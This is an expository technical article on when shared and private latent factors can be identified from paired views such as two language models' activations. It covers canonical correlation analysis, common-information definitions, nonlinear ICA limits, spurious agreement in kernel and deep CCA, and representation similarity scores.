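# Identifiability of shared and private latent factors in learned representations

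## What shared and private factors are, and what it means to identify them

When two language models process the same sentence, each computes its output from activations, which are long vectors of numbers produced at every layer. The two models' vectors usually differ in length, and no coordinate in one corresponds to a coordinate in the other. Still, they should encode some of the same information, perhaps that the sentence is about money and that its tone is hostile. Other information may be encoded in only one model, such as how its tokenizer split the words. The study of shared and private latent factors is about how to separate these two kinds of information using only the vectors. Identifiability is a question that comes before the choice of algorithm, namely whether even an unlimited supply of vectors would be enough to determine what is shared and what is private.

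The question is much older than language models. In 1936 the statistician Harold Hotelling wanted to know what children's reading and arithmetic scores had in common. Information theorists took up a version of it in the 1970s, and radio engineers face it when two base stations pick up the same user's faint signal. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) traces the problem through four research communities that worked on it largely independently. They still use different terms for the shared factor, including "common factor" and "content".

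### The general model

Write x_k for the activations of model k. The general model, as Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Generalized Canonical Correlation Analysis*, write it, is

x_k = v_k(g, c_k), for k = 1, …, K.

Each x_k is a *view*, one of several measurements of the same underlying situation. The vector g is the *shared factor*, which influences every view. The vector c_k is the *private factor* of view k, which influences only that view and includes measurement noise. Shared and private factors are both latent, meaning they are unobserved variables that help generate the views. The *mixing function* v_k maps g and c_k to the observed x_k, and it can differ completely between views.

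The researcher observes the activations of all K models on each of many sentences, but not g, c_k or v_k. These samples are paired by sentence, and that pairing is the only evidence that the views share anything.

Taken alone, the equation rules out nothing. Stack all the views into one long vector, call that vector g, leave every c_k empty, and let v_k pick out the k-th piece. The equation holds, and everything counts as shared. All the content therefore lies in further assumptions, some about how the factors are distributed and some about the mixing functions. Earlier work by Lyu and colleagues, which Karakasis and Sidiropoulos build on, takes g and all the private factors to be independent of one another and each v_k to be smooth and invertible. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos ask for less:

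p(g, c_1, …, c_K) = p(g) · p(c_1 | g) · … · p(c_K | g).

Private factors may now depend on the shared factor g. For example, a hostile tone, which both models encode, may make a private feature of one model more likely to appear. But the private factors are conditionally independent given g, so once g is fixed, observing one view gives no further information about another.

Models can combine the shared and private parts in different ways. The additive model in *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA* (2026) multiplies the shared vector by a view-specific matrix, adds private variation, and applies a smooth invertible function to the sum. Inverting that function recovers only the sum, in which the shared part is still combined with private variation, whereas inverting v_k in the general model recovers g alongside c_k.

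### What can serve as a view

Shared and private factors can be defined for any set of vectors that can be sampled jointly. In one of Karakasis and Saad's examples, several people perform the same task in a brain scanner. The response to the task is shared, and each brain's spontaneous activity is private. In another, researchers record a speaker with a microphone and with sensors on the tongue and lips. The spoken sounds are shared, while sensor noise is private to the sensor recording and the acoustics of the room are private to the microphone recording.

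Neural networks can provide views in several ways. Two models can process the same text, or an image encoder and a text encoder can process a photograph and its caption, so that each modality is a view. Two agents can work on the same task, and each agent's private factor then includes the instructions and observations that only it received. Two layers of a single model can also serve as views, but only the earlier layer can have a private factor. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define activations recursively as a^(l) = f^(l)(a^(l−1)), so each layer is a function of the one before. A later layer can therefore drop information but cannot add any.

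In every case the researcher looks for an encoder, a function f_k that maps x_k to an estimate of g. The estimate can go wrong in two ways. It may contain private information (*leakage*), or it may be a function of g that discards part of g (*coarsening*).

### Identifiability and its ambiguities

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the formal definition. A family of probability distributions P_θ, with parameters θ, is identifiable if P_θ = P_θ′ implies θ = θ′. In the general model, θ would consist of the mixing functions and the distributions of g and the c_k. Identifiability thus means that only one setting of θ can produce a given data distribution. This depends on the model's assumptions and not on the estimation method, so a better optimizer cannot make an unidentifiable model identifiable.

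One example is a simulated coin. A program draws a number z from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if z is at least zero. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. With a million flips, we could estimate that ratio very accurately, but no number of flips would let us distinguish μ = 1, σ = 2 from μ = 10, σ = 20.

The coin example also shows that the strict definition is too strict to be useful, since the ratio can be recovered exactly even though μ and σ cannot. Most theorems on latent factors establish identifiability *up to* some ambiguity, which is a set of changes to the factors that the mixing functions can offset, leaving the data unchanged. The common ambiguities are listed below.

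| Ambiguity | Change that leaves the data as they were | What remains recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Renumber the factors | Each factor, in no particular order |
| Rescaling | Double a factor and halve its weight in the mixing | Each factor, up to its unit and sign |
| Rotation | Turn a group of factors by an orthogonal matrix | The space the group spans, but no single axis |
| Function of each factor | Replace a factor by an invertible function of itself | Each factor, with the spacing of its values distorted |
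| Function of a block | Replace a group by an invertible function of the whole group | The information in the group, taken together |

The last row governs most of what is known about shared factors, and one line of algebra shows why. For any invertible function γ,

v_k(g, c_k) = v_k(γ⁻¹(γ(g)), c_k).

If we replace the shared factor g with γ(g), where γ is an invertible function, and have the mixing functions first undo γ, the model produces the same views. Suppose g consists of topic and tone. A method that recovers g up to such a function returns two numbers from which someone who knew γ could compute topic and tone, but neither number has to be topic or tone itself. The factor is then *block-identifiable*, meaning that it is recovered as a group, with nothing from outside mixed in. This is enough to support the claim that both models encode tone, but not the claim that the second coordinate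 is tone. Stronger assumptions can narrow the possible choices of γ. *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (2025) narrows them to affine maps, which multiply by a matrix and add a shift, by restricting how the latent factors may be distributed.

When the views contain noise, a researcher could know every mixing function exactly and still be unable to compute g for a particular sentence, because the noise cannot be removed completely. Hyvärinen and colleagues therefore define identifiability for parameters and speak only loosely of identifying latent variables. Another problem is specific to language models, which have no list of true factors to check against. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat an identifiability result as fixing a class of explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish. Which explanations belong to the same class depends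 on how the data vary. They point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in the training pairs, even a method with a proof of identifiability will not separate the two.

### Why a single view is not enough

If the mixing is linear, a researcher can often find the factors from the first model's activations alone, without a second model. Let x = As, where the components of s are independent and non-Gaussian and A is an invertible matrix. Then A is identifiable up to permutation and rescaling, and independent component analysis (ICA) uses this fact to recover the components. Roughly, a sum of independent variables is closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian combinations of the observed coordinates are the original components. This argument fails when the components are Gaussian. If s is standard Gaussian, any rotation of s has the same distribution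 as s, so the data cannot be used to determine which rotation is the true one.

When the mixing is nonlinear, independence is not enough to identify even non-Gaussian factors. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the argument to a construction that Georges Darmois published in 1952. It starts with two observed coordinates, a and b, which may depend on each other in any way. A new variable z is the probability, given this value of a, that the second coordinate falls below b. This is the rank of b, on a scale from 0 to 1, among the values that occur with that a. For a continuous distribution, these ranks are spread evenly whatever a is, so z is independent of a. For two standard Gaussian coordinates with correlation ρ, for example, z = Φ((b − ρa)/√(1 − ρ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The pair (a, z) still determines (a, b), so a and z are independent variables that generate the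 data perfectly, even though a is just one of the raw measurements.

The choice of a is also arbitrary. One can first apply any invertible function to the data, then choose a coordinate of the result and construct its independent partner in the same way. Stretching each variable afterwards can give it any distribution, including that of a true factor. Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalized the construction in 1999. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, by independence alone, any observed variable could be considered an independent component.

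In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a variant for disentanglement, the attempt to learn representations in which each coordinate follows one factor. If z is a vector of at least two independent factors with a density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of f(z) changes with every coordinate of z almost everywhere. For two standard Gaussian factors, a 45-degree rotation is one such function. For other continuous distributions, one can convert each factor to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back. A representation that is disentangled with respect to z is then entangled with respect to f(z), and the observations are equally consistent with either being the true factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning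 of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that infinite data would not change this.

The theorem covers arbitrary mixing, but real data might have structure that steers a learning method toward the right answer. To look for signs of this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven image data sets, with 50 random seeds for each setting. The random seed and the tuning parameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without the true labels. These results show that one cannot count on helpful structure, though they don't show that it is absent everywhere, since they cover one generation of methods on mostly synthetic images.

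A second view provides a different kind of structure. Suppose view 1 contains two independent standard Gaussian variables, g and c_1. Then (g + c_1)/√2 and (g − c_1)/√2 are also independent standard Gaussian variables, and view 1 alone gives no reason to prefer either pair. If view 2 also contains g, the true g has correlation 1 with it, while (g + c_1)/√2 has a correlation of only 0.71. Paired views therefore reveal any mixing of shared and private factors. They don't reveal mixing within g when g has several components, because mixing them the same way in both views leaves the views in agreement. This is why many theorems guarantee recovery of the shared factor only as a block.

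### Two definitions of what two variables have in common

So far, "shared" has referred to g in an assumed model. Information theory offers definitions that require only the joint distribution of two variables X and Y, without mixing functions. Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, illustrate the idea with two sets of pictures, one of airplanes and one of unicorns, all against a blue sky. The information common to both sets should be the number of bits needed to describe the sky. Two proposals from the 1970s make this idea precise, but they give different answers. Both use entropy, H(W), the average number of bits needed to describe a variable W, and mutual information, I(X;Y), the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other.

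Péter Gács and János Körner (1973) take the most informative variable that each view can compute alone:

maximize H(W) subject to W = φ(X) = ψ(Y),

where φ and ψ are any deterministic functions. Karakasis and Saad picture two camera systems at a road junction, from different manufacturers and with different label sets. One labels an object "car" where the other distinguishes "sedan" from "SUV". Each can work out "light vehicle" from its own label, and the two always agree on it. To find the best W for variables with finitely many values, draw the values of X as dots on the left and those of Y as dots on the right, and join two dots whenever that pair can occur. W has to stay the same along every line, so it can at most record which connected piece of the drawing one is in.

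Aaron Wyner (1975) takes the least informative variable that makes the views conditionally independent:

minimize I(X,Y; W) subject to X and Y being independent given W.

For example, suppose two microphones record one speaker, each with its own noise. Neither recording determines the voice exactly, but the voice accounts for all the dependence between the recordings. Taking the minimum is essential because W = (X, Y), the earlier solution that stacks both observations, always satisfies the constraint.

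The mutual information I(X;Y) is at least Gács and Körner's common information and at most Wyner's. Both quantities can be understood through a communication problem in which a sender describes X to one receiver and Y to another, using a common link that reaches both and a private link to each. Wyner's common information is the least traffic the common link can carry while total traffic stays at its minimum. Gács and Körner's is the most traffic the common link can carry without sending either receiver bits it doesn't need to recover its own variable.

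Two binary examples show when the definitions agree. In the first, S, A and B are independent fair coin flips, with X = (S, A) and Y = (S, B). In the drawing, the values with S = 0 form one connected piece and those with S = 1 form another, so the Gács–Körner variable is S, which has 1 bit of entropy. A and B are independent given S, so S also satisfies Wyner's constraint. Wyner's common information is therefore 1 bit, as is the mutual information between X and Y.

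Now let X be a fair bit and let Y be a copy of X that noise flips with probability 0.1. All four combinations can occur, so the drawing is a single connected piece, W has to be constant, and the Gács–Körner quantity is 0. The mutual information is 1 − h(0.1), about 0.53 bit, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Wyner's best W is a hidden fair bit. X and Y are each a copy of it, flipped independently with probability a = ½(1 − √0.8), about 0.053, so they differ with probability 2a(1 − a) = 0.1. Wyner's common information is then 1 + h(0.1) − 2h(a), about 0.87 bit.

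| Pair of variables | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared bit, one private bit each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair bit and a copy flipped with probability 0.1 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Fair bit and a copy flipped with probability 0.001 | 0 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| Two Gaussian variables with correlation 0.9 | 0 | 1.20 | 2.12 |

All values are in bits. In the third row, a flip rate of one in a thousand reduces the Gács–Körner quantity from 1 to 0 but barely changes the other two measures. The Gaussian row matters because activations are continuous. Two jointly Gaussian variables have nothing in common in Gács and Körner's sense unless they are perfectly correlated.

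The flipped bit is also a small example of non-identifiability. We can describe it as a hidden bit W with private noise in both views, or treat X itself as the shared factor, with noise only in Y. Both descriptions fit the general model, satisfy conditional independence, and give the same table of probabilities. Wyner's criterion selects the hidden bit because it carries 0.87 bit of information about the two views, compared with 1 bit for X. That choice is based on economy, since the data fit both descriptions equally well.

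Under noise, then, "shared" has no single meaning. "Both models encode hostility" may mean that the same hostility label can be computed without error from either model's activations. It may also mean that hostility explains why the two sets of activations are correlated, even though neither set determines it exactly. *Gacs-Korner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (2022) relaxes the first definition so that a network can learn W from data. W may be random, provided that its distribution given X matches its distribution given Y. Even under this definition, the flipped bit's common information is still 0, because an exact match forces W to have the same distribution given each of the four values. Training replaces the exact requirement with a penalty on mismatch, so the strength of the penalty helps decide how much counts as shared.

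Adding views can widen the gap between the Gács–Körner and Wyner definitions, even without noise. Let U, V and T be independent bits, and let three views contain (U, V), (V, T) and (T, U). Every pair of views shares one bit, but no information can be computed from each of the three views separately, so the Gács–Körner quantity is 0. Wyner's variable must still contain all 3 bits to explain the dependence among the views. In general, adding a view never raises the Gács–Körner quantity or lowers Wyner's.

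Two language models with fixed weights pose the opposite difficulty, because the sentence fully determines their activations. If different sentences always produce different activations in each model, then either model's vector determines the sentence, and therefore the other model's vector. By Gács and Körner's definition, everything is then shared and the private factors are empty, because φ and ψ can be arbitrarily complicated, even lookup tables of all sentences. To define private features in this case, a researcher has to restrict φ and ψ, for instance to linear functions, or treat fine detail in the activations as noise.

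Each definition corresponds to an assumption about the general model. If the private factors are independent given g, then the views are conditionally independent given g, as Wyner's definition requires. If every v_k is *partially invertible*, meaning that x_k determines g exactly even where it does not determine c_k, then g is a function of each view alone, as Gács and Körner's definition requires. S meets both constraints in the example with one shared bit, but no variable does in the example with the flipped bit. When such a variable exists, it is unique up to relabelling. The proof belongs with the case of non-invertible mixing.

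## Correlation between views: what it recovers and when it misleads

If each view determines the shared factor exactly, some function of x_1 always equals some function of x_2, and a researcher can look for the factor by searching for such a pair. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Hotelling devised for the reading and arithmetic scores, searches only among linear functions. This restriction makes the problem solvable in a few lines of algebra and limits how much agreement the search itself can create. Such agreement becomes a serious problem when the functions are flexible.

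### How CCA works

Suppose both views have mean zero. CCA chooses two weight vectors, q_1 and q_2, that maximize the correlation between the weighted sums q_1ᵀx_1 and q_2ᵀx_2. Rescaling the weights does not change a correlation, so we can require both sums to have variance 1. The problem is then to

maximize q_1ᵀ Σ_12 q_2 subject to q_1ᵀ Σ_11 q_1 = 1 and q_2ᵀ Σ_22 q_2 = 1.

Here Σ_11 and Σ_22 are the covariance matrices within each view, and Σ_12 contains the covariances between the coordinates of view 1 and those of view 2.

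*Whitening* simplifies the constraints. It multiplies each view by the inverse square root of its covariance matrix, so that the new coordinates are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. Directions in which the original view varied a lot now count no more than directions in which it varied little. The covariance between the whitened views is

M = Σ_11^(−1/2) Σ_12 Σ_22^(−1/2),

and the task is to find the unit vectors u and v that make uᵀMv as large as possible. The singular value decomposition of M gives them directly. Its largest singular value, σ_1, is the highest correlation that any pair of weighted sums can reach. The matching singular vectors become the weights once we undo the whitening. The other singular values are the correlations of further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. Together they are the *canonical correlations*, and an invertible linear transformation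 of either view leaves them all unchanged.

For jointly Gaussian views, the canonical correlations σ_i also determine the mutual information, −½ Σ log(1 − σ_i²), and Wyner's common information, ½ Σ log((1 + σ_i)/(1 − σ_i)). If a canonical correlation is 1, a linear function of one view equals a linear function of the other, so Gács and Körner's common information is positive. It can also be positive when every canonical correlation is below 1, because views that are not jointly Gaussian can have a nonlinear function in common.

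### A weak shared factor among strong private ones

Let g, c_1 and c_2 be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

x_1 = (g + 3c_1, g − 3c_1) and x_2 = (g + 3c_2, g − 3c_2).

The private factor accounts for 9 of the 10 units of variance in every coordinate. But it cancels when we add the two coordinates of a view, so the weights (1, 1) give 2g in both views, and the correlation between the two sums is 1. Scaling the sum to variance 1 gives g, up to sign.

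The matrix calculation gives the same answer. Within each view, the direction (1, 1)/√2 has variance 2 and the direction (1, −1)/√2 has variance 18. All four entries of Σ_12 are 1, because only g connects the views. After whitening, all four entries of M are ½. Its singular values are 1 and 0, so the views are perfectly correlated along the first direction and uncorrelated along the second.

Principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions by their variance, returns c_1 from the first view and c_2 from the second. Stacking the views into one four-coordinate vector doesn't help, because each private factor still has a direction with variance 18, while the direction of g has variance 4. If we add independent noise of variance 1 to every coordinate, the best CCA weights are still (1, 1), but the top correlation falls from 1 to 2/3 and CCA returns g plus noise.

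Karakasis and Saad present a theorem by Ibrahim and Sidiropoulos that covers the general linear case. Let X_k be the matrix of view k's activations, with N rows for the samples and M_k columns for the coordinates. Without noise, the model is

X_k = G S_kᵀ + C_k H_kᵀ.

The D columns of G contain the values of the shared factors, the L_k columns of C_k contain those of the private factors, and S_k and H_k contain the mixing weights. The theorem has two conditions:

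- The columns of G, C_1 and C_2, taken together, are linearly independent.
- For each view, the columns of S_k and H_k, taken together, are linearly independent.

CCA then recovers exactly the column space of G. The first condition requires at least as many samples as shared and private dimensions in total, N ≥ D + L_1 + L_2. The second requires each view k to have at least as many coordinates as it has shared and private dimensions, M_k ≥ D + L_k.

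The proof is short. Under the second condition, the columns of X_k span the same space as G and C_k together. The canonical pairs with correlation 1 are the vectors that lie in both views' column spaces, which under the first condition are only the linear combinations of the columns of G. The factors can be correlated and of any strength, as long as none is an exact linear combination of the others. Lyu and Fu (2019), in *Nonlinear Multiview Analysis*, state the result as recovery of Θg, for some invertible matrix Θ, however strong the private factors are.

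A researcher can check some of this in a network by comparing the rank of each X_k, which equals D + L_k when there is no noise, with the number of samples. The researcher cannot tell from the data whether a direction that both views contain is one they care about. For example, if two language models use the same tokenizer, the way it splits words is a shared factor, and CCA will return it along with topic and tone.

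### More than two views

With K views there are several ways to score overall agreement. Kettenring collected five criteria, which coincide for two views and can give different answers for more. One of them, MAXVAR, looks for a consensus matrix G with orthonormal columns that every view can approximate linearly:

minimize Σ_k ‖X_k Q_k − G‖² subject to GᵀG = I.

For a given G, finding each Q_k is an ordinary least-squares problem. The best G consists of the D leading eigenvectors of the sum of the K projections onto the views' column spaces. A vector that lies in all K column spaces is an eigenvector with eigenvalue K, the largest possible.

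Extra views make recovery easier, because a private direction can pass for a shared one only if every view contains it. Sørensen and colleagues proved a K-view version of the linear theorem, in which the number of samples must satisfy

D + (L_1 + … + L_K)/(K − 1) ≤ N.

Karakasis and Saad give an example with 1,000 samples, 10 shared dimensions and 800 private dimensions in every view. With five views, the left side of the inequality is 1,010, which exceeds the number of samples, so recovery is impossible. A sixth view reduces it to 970, which satisfies the inequality. The inequality is necessary for recovery, and numerical experiments suggest that it is also sufficient in typical cases, given enough coordinates in each view. These guarantees are for the intersection of the column spaces, which MAXVAR does not always find. In experiments by Sørensen and colleagues, MAXVAR failed when the views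 were only approximately low-rank, while an algorithm that fixed each view's rank in advance succeeded.

### Separating the individual factors

If topic and tone are both shared between views and have the same canonical correlation, canonical correlation analysis (CCA) recovers the plane they span but not the direction of each factor within it. Gaussian factors in a single view have the same rotation ambiguity.

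Non-Gaussian factors remove this ambiguity. *Multi-View Independent Component Analysis with Shared and Individual Sources* (Pandeva and Forré, 2022) studies the model x_k = A_k(s_k + ε_k), where s_k stacks the shared and private sources of view k and ε_k is Gaussian noise. If the sources are mutually independent and non-Gaussian, each mixing matrix A_k has full column rank, and there are at least two views, then the data determine the number of shared sources, and determine each A_k up to the order and signs of its columns. Topic and tone can then be identified separately, and so can the private sources. Because of the noise, the data determine the distributions of the sources but not their values for each sentence.

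Differences in noise can also make components identifiable. In *Shared Independent Component Analysis for Multi-Subject Neuroimaging*, Richard, Ablin and colleagues (2021) proved that, in a model with at least three views and no private sources apart from noise, even Gaussian components are identifiable if no two have the same noise variances across the views. CCA for several views can still fail to separate such components, because it needs distinct eigenvalues. When two eigenvalues were close, a small error in the covariances was enough to mix the two components completely. The space they span is much more stable, so in analyses of real activations the shared subspace is often more reliable than any single canonical direction.

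### How agreement can be manufactured

The sample-size condition in the linear theorem is easy to violate. For example, we might use 5,000 sentences to compare 4,096-neuron layers from two unrelated language models. After we subtract the means, each neuron's values form a vector in a 4,999-dimensional space. If no neuron is redundant, each model's neurons span 4,096 of those dimensions, so the two spans must overlap in at least 4,096 + 4,096 − 4,999 = 3,193 dimensions. CCA therefore finds at least 3,193 correlations of exactly 1, even though the models are unrelated. On new sentences, the same CCA weights would produce correlations near zero.

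Kernel CCA, which allows nonlinear functions, makes this problem much worse. With a Gaussian kernel, each candidate function is a weighted sum of N bumps, one centered on each training sample. The function's values on the N samples form a point in N-dimensional space. Let d_k be the dimension of the set of points that functions of view k can reach. The two sets intersect in at least d_1 + d_2 − N dimensions, so if d_1 + d_2 exceeds N, some function of view 1 agrees perfectly with some function of view 2 on every training sample. If the samples are distinct, Gaussian bumps can produce any N values. Subtracting the mean removes one dimension, so d_1 = d_2 = N − 1 and the two sets are identical. Every canonical correlation is then 1 for any data.

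Kernel CCA therefore needs a penalty on the size of the functions, with weight λ. Fukumizu, Bach and Gretton proved that, under regularity conditions, the estimated functions converge to the right ones if λ shrinks to zero more slowly than N^(−1/3). For a fixed sample, however, the result can depend on the settings as much as on the data. As the bumps become narrower, the penalized correlation approaches 1/(1 + λ) for any pair of views, which is about 0.91 when λ = 0.1. Karakasis and Saad conclude that a kernel correlation is informative only when compared with the value that the same settings give for unrelated views.

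In 2013 Andrew and colleagues replaced the kernel with a neural network for each view. Their method, deep CCA, trains the networks to maximize the canonical correlations between their outputs. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos showed how this can go wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 training sentences and each network outputs one number. If both networks map one sentence to +22.4, another to −22.4, and the remaining 998 to zero, both outputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 1. With N samples and D outputs each, the networks can do the same by mapping N − D − 1 samples to zero and the other D + 1 to suitable nonzero points.

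Any two sentences would have worked equally well, so the outputs are a *trivial solution* that carries no information about what the views share. The whitening constraint rules out networks with constant output, but not this solution. Andrew and colleagues also add a small constant to the variances they estimate, which stabilizes the calculation without restricting the networks. The construction assumes networks flexible enough to produce arbitrary values on the training samples. It proves that a trivial solution can score as well as a good one on the training objective, but not that training usually ends in a trivial solution.

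One response is to add a decoder for each view that reconstructs the view from its encoding. This prevents the networks from mapping 998 different sentences to the same point. But flexible networks can still assign every sentence its own arbitrary code, which the decoders memorize. Reconstruction also encourages leakage of private information, since rebuilding a view may require it. The discussion of non-invertible mixing covers cross-reconstruction, a different remedy.

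### From recovering factors to scoring similarity

In the late 2010s, researchers began to use CCA to measure how similar two network layers are, rather than to recover a shared factor. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) reduced each layer to its leading principal components, typically enough to explain 99% of the variance, and then averaged the canonical correlations. Using this score, they found that layers converge from the bottom of the network upward during training. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues proposed projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to canonical directions that account for more of the original activations. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) describes this weighting as a way to reduce the influence of noisy, low-variance directions. In the example with g and 3c, however, the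 shared factor is the low-variance direction.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, raised a more basic objection. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are samples, and its activations have full rank, an invertible linear transformation can turn them into the activations of any other such layer of the same width. A score that is unchanged by these transformations, such as plain CCA, must then be the same for both layers when they are compared with any third. SVCCA and PWCCA take variance into account, so they are not strictly invariant, but they also did badly in a practical test.

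Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network from different random starting weights and checked how often a layer's most similar layer in another copy was the one at the same depth. The match was correct 1.4% of the time with mean CCA correlation, 9.9% to 15.1% with SVCCA, depending on the variant, 11.1% with PWCCA, and 99.3% with centered kernel alignment (CKA), the measure they proposed. But all the measures did reasonably well on Transformers, whose layers all had the same width.

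Linear CKA is ‖Σ_12‖² / (‖Σ_11‖ ‖Σ_22‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It omits the whitening step, so high-variance directions dominate the score. This helps match layers but can hide a weak shared factor. The scores below are computed from the exact covariances for the example with g and 3c.

| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest canonical correlation | 1 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.5 |
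| SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, keeping 90% of the variance | 0 |
| PWCCA | 0.25 |
| Linear CKA | 0.012 |

Both views determine g exactly, yet most of these scores indicate only moderate similarity or none. With a 90% threshold, SVCCA discards g before computing correlations. A low similarity score is therefore weak evidence that two models share nothing.

### How researchers judge these scores now

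*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that CKA has largely replaced SVCCA for comparing independently trained networks. But CKA is also sensitive to sample size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) considers independent representations with d_x and d_y uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, and calculates that the squared Frobenius norm of their sample cross-covariance averages d_x d_y/(n − 1), where n is the number of samples. Wider models therefore look more similar by chance. Deeper models do too if researchers compare all pairs of layers and report the best match.

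Their correction is to shuffle the pairing of inputs between the two models, recompute the score many times, and count only the part of the real score that exceeds a high percentile of the shuffled scores. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, each shuffled score must also be a maximum over layers. In the example of two unrelated models and 5,000 sentences, shuffling would also produce 3,193 perfect correlations, which would show that the original ones are meaningless.

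Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that networks converge on the same representation of the world as they grow, even across images and text. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions. The correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and SVCCA also lost its upward trend. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a score that measures only whether each input has the same nearest neighbors in both models. So the evidence for convergence is good for local neighborhoods but weak for overall geometry.

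The width explanation may need refining. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) links CKA's chance level to effective dimension, roughly the number of directions that carry substantial variance. Its preregistered test reduced every model to 128 principal components and indicated that width did not drive the trend with model size. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that sampling only some of a network's neurons also distorts both SVCCA and CKA.

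No similarity measure clearly outperforms the others across benchmarks. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compares 24 measures on six tests, including two that check whether models with similar accuracy or similar predictions also receive high similarity scores. On these two tests, *From Layers to Networks* (2026) reports rank correlations from −0.33 to 0.11 for PWCCA, −0.30 to 0.49 for SVCCA and −0.20 to 0.52 for CKA, depending on the setting. CKA's advantage over SVCCA is much smaller on these tests than in the layer-matching test of 2019.

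*Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) applies SVCCA to language models, but replaces the average of the canonical correlations with the sum of their Fisher z-transforms, ½ log((1 + σ_i)/(1 − σ_i)). For jointly Gaussian activations, this sum is exactly Wyner's common information between the retained components. The sum becomes infinite if any sample correlation reaches 1, which must happen when the two models' retained components together outnumber the samples.

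## Invertible mixing with independent factors: recovering both kinds

CCA recovers the shared space under linear mixing, however strong the private factors are. But flexible nonlinear functions may agree perfectly on the training samples without recovering the shared factor. In *Understanding Latent Correlation-Based Multiview Learning and Self-Supervision*, Lyu, Fu and colleagues (2021) gave conditions under which agreement identifies the shared factor despite nonlinear mixing, given unlimited data. They also tried to recover the private factors, which CCA ignores.

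### The model and the learning problem

Take the general model x_k = v_k(g, c_k) with two views. Lyu and colleagues make three assumptions:

- Each v_k is smooth and invertible, so x_k determines both g and c_k. The two functions can be completely different.
- The shared factor and the two private factors are independent: p(g, c_1, c_2) = p(g) p(c_1) p(c_2). Coordinates within g may still depend on one another.
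- The researcher knows the number of shared dimensions, D, and the numbers of private dimensions, L_1 and L_2.

Invertibility is a strong requirement when the data are noisy. If each of a view's M_k coordinates has its own independent noise, the private factor has M_k dimensions, so no smooth invertible function can fit both that noise and the shared factor g into M_k coordinates. Independence is also restrictive, since it fails if a hostile tone makes some private feature of one model more likely. The discussion of non-invertible mixing covers what the method does when these assumptions fail.

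Each encoder returns two blocks, f_k(x_k) = (a_k, b_k). The shared block a_k has D coordinates and the private block b_k has L_k. The ideal problem is to

maximize E[a_1ᵀa_2]

subject to three constraints. Each a_k must be whitened and have mean zero, each f_k must be invertible, and a_k must be independent of b_k. Under whitening, E‖a_1 − a_2‖² = 2D − 2E[a_1ᵀa_2], so maximizing correlation is the same as minimizing the distance between the shared blocks.

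Neural networks cannot easily satisfy the last two constraints exactly, so the trainable version replaces them with penalties. It minimizes a weighted sum of three terms:

- Agreement: the average of ‖u − a_1‖² + ‖u − a_2‖², where u is a consensus vector for each sample, whitened across the samples.
- Reconstruction: the average squared error of two decoders that rebuild each x_k from (a_k, b_k). This term encourages invertibility.
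- Independence: an estimate, for each view, of the maximal correlation between a_k and b_k.

Maximal correlation is the highest correlation that any function φ of one variable can have with any function τ of another. It detects dependence that ordinary correlation misses. For example, if a is standard Gaussian and b = a², their correlation is 0, but choosing φ(a) = a² and τ(b) = b raises it to 1. φ and τ can also take whole blocks of variables as input. If a contains two independent fair bits and b is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise, b is independent of each bit separately, but a function of both bits predicts it perfectly. As Karakasis and Saad note, maximal correlation is zero only if the two blocks are independent.

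Two small networks serve as φ and τ for each view. Training adjusts their weights to raise the correlation and the encoder's weights to lower it. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence of independence, because φ and τ may have failed to find a dependence that exists.

### Why agreement isolates the shared factor

Lyu and colleagues conclude that every solution of the ideal problem has a_k = γ(g) for some invertible γ, so g is block-identifiable. This result doesn't need the independence constraint. With that constraint, they also conclude that b_k = δ_k(c_k) for some invertible δ_k.

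The proof begins by noting that perfect agreement is possible. Because each v_k is invertible, the encoders could compute g from either view and whiten it. Every optimal solution must therefore agree perfectly. If we write a_k as a function h_k of the underlying factors, this means

h_1(g, c_1) = h_2(g, c_2).

If c_1 changes while g and c_2 stay fixed, the right side stays the same, so the left side must too. Therefore h_1 cannot depend on c_1. The same argument applies to h_2. The argument depends on the factors being independent, which ensures that any value of c_1 can occur with any g and c_2.

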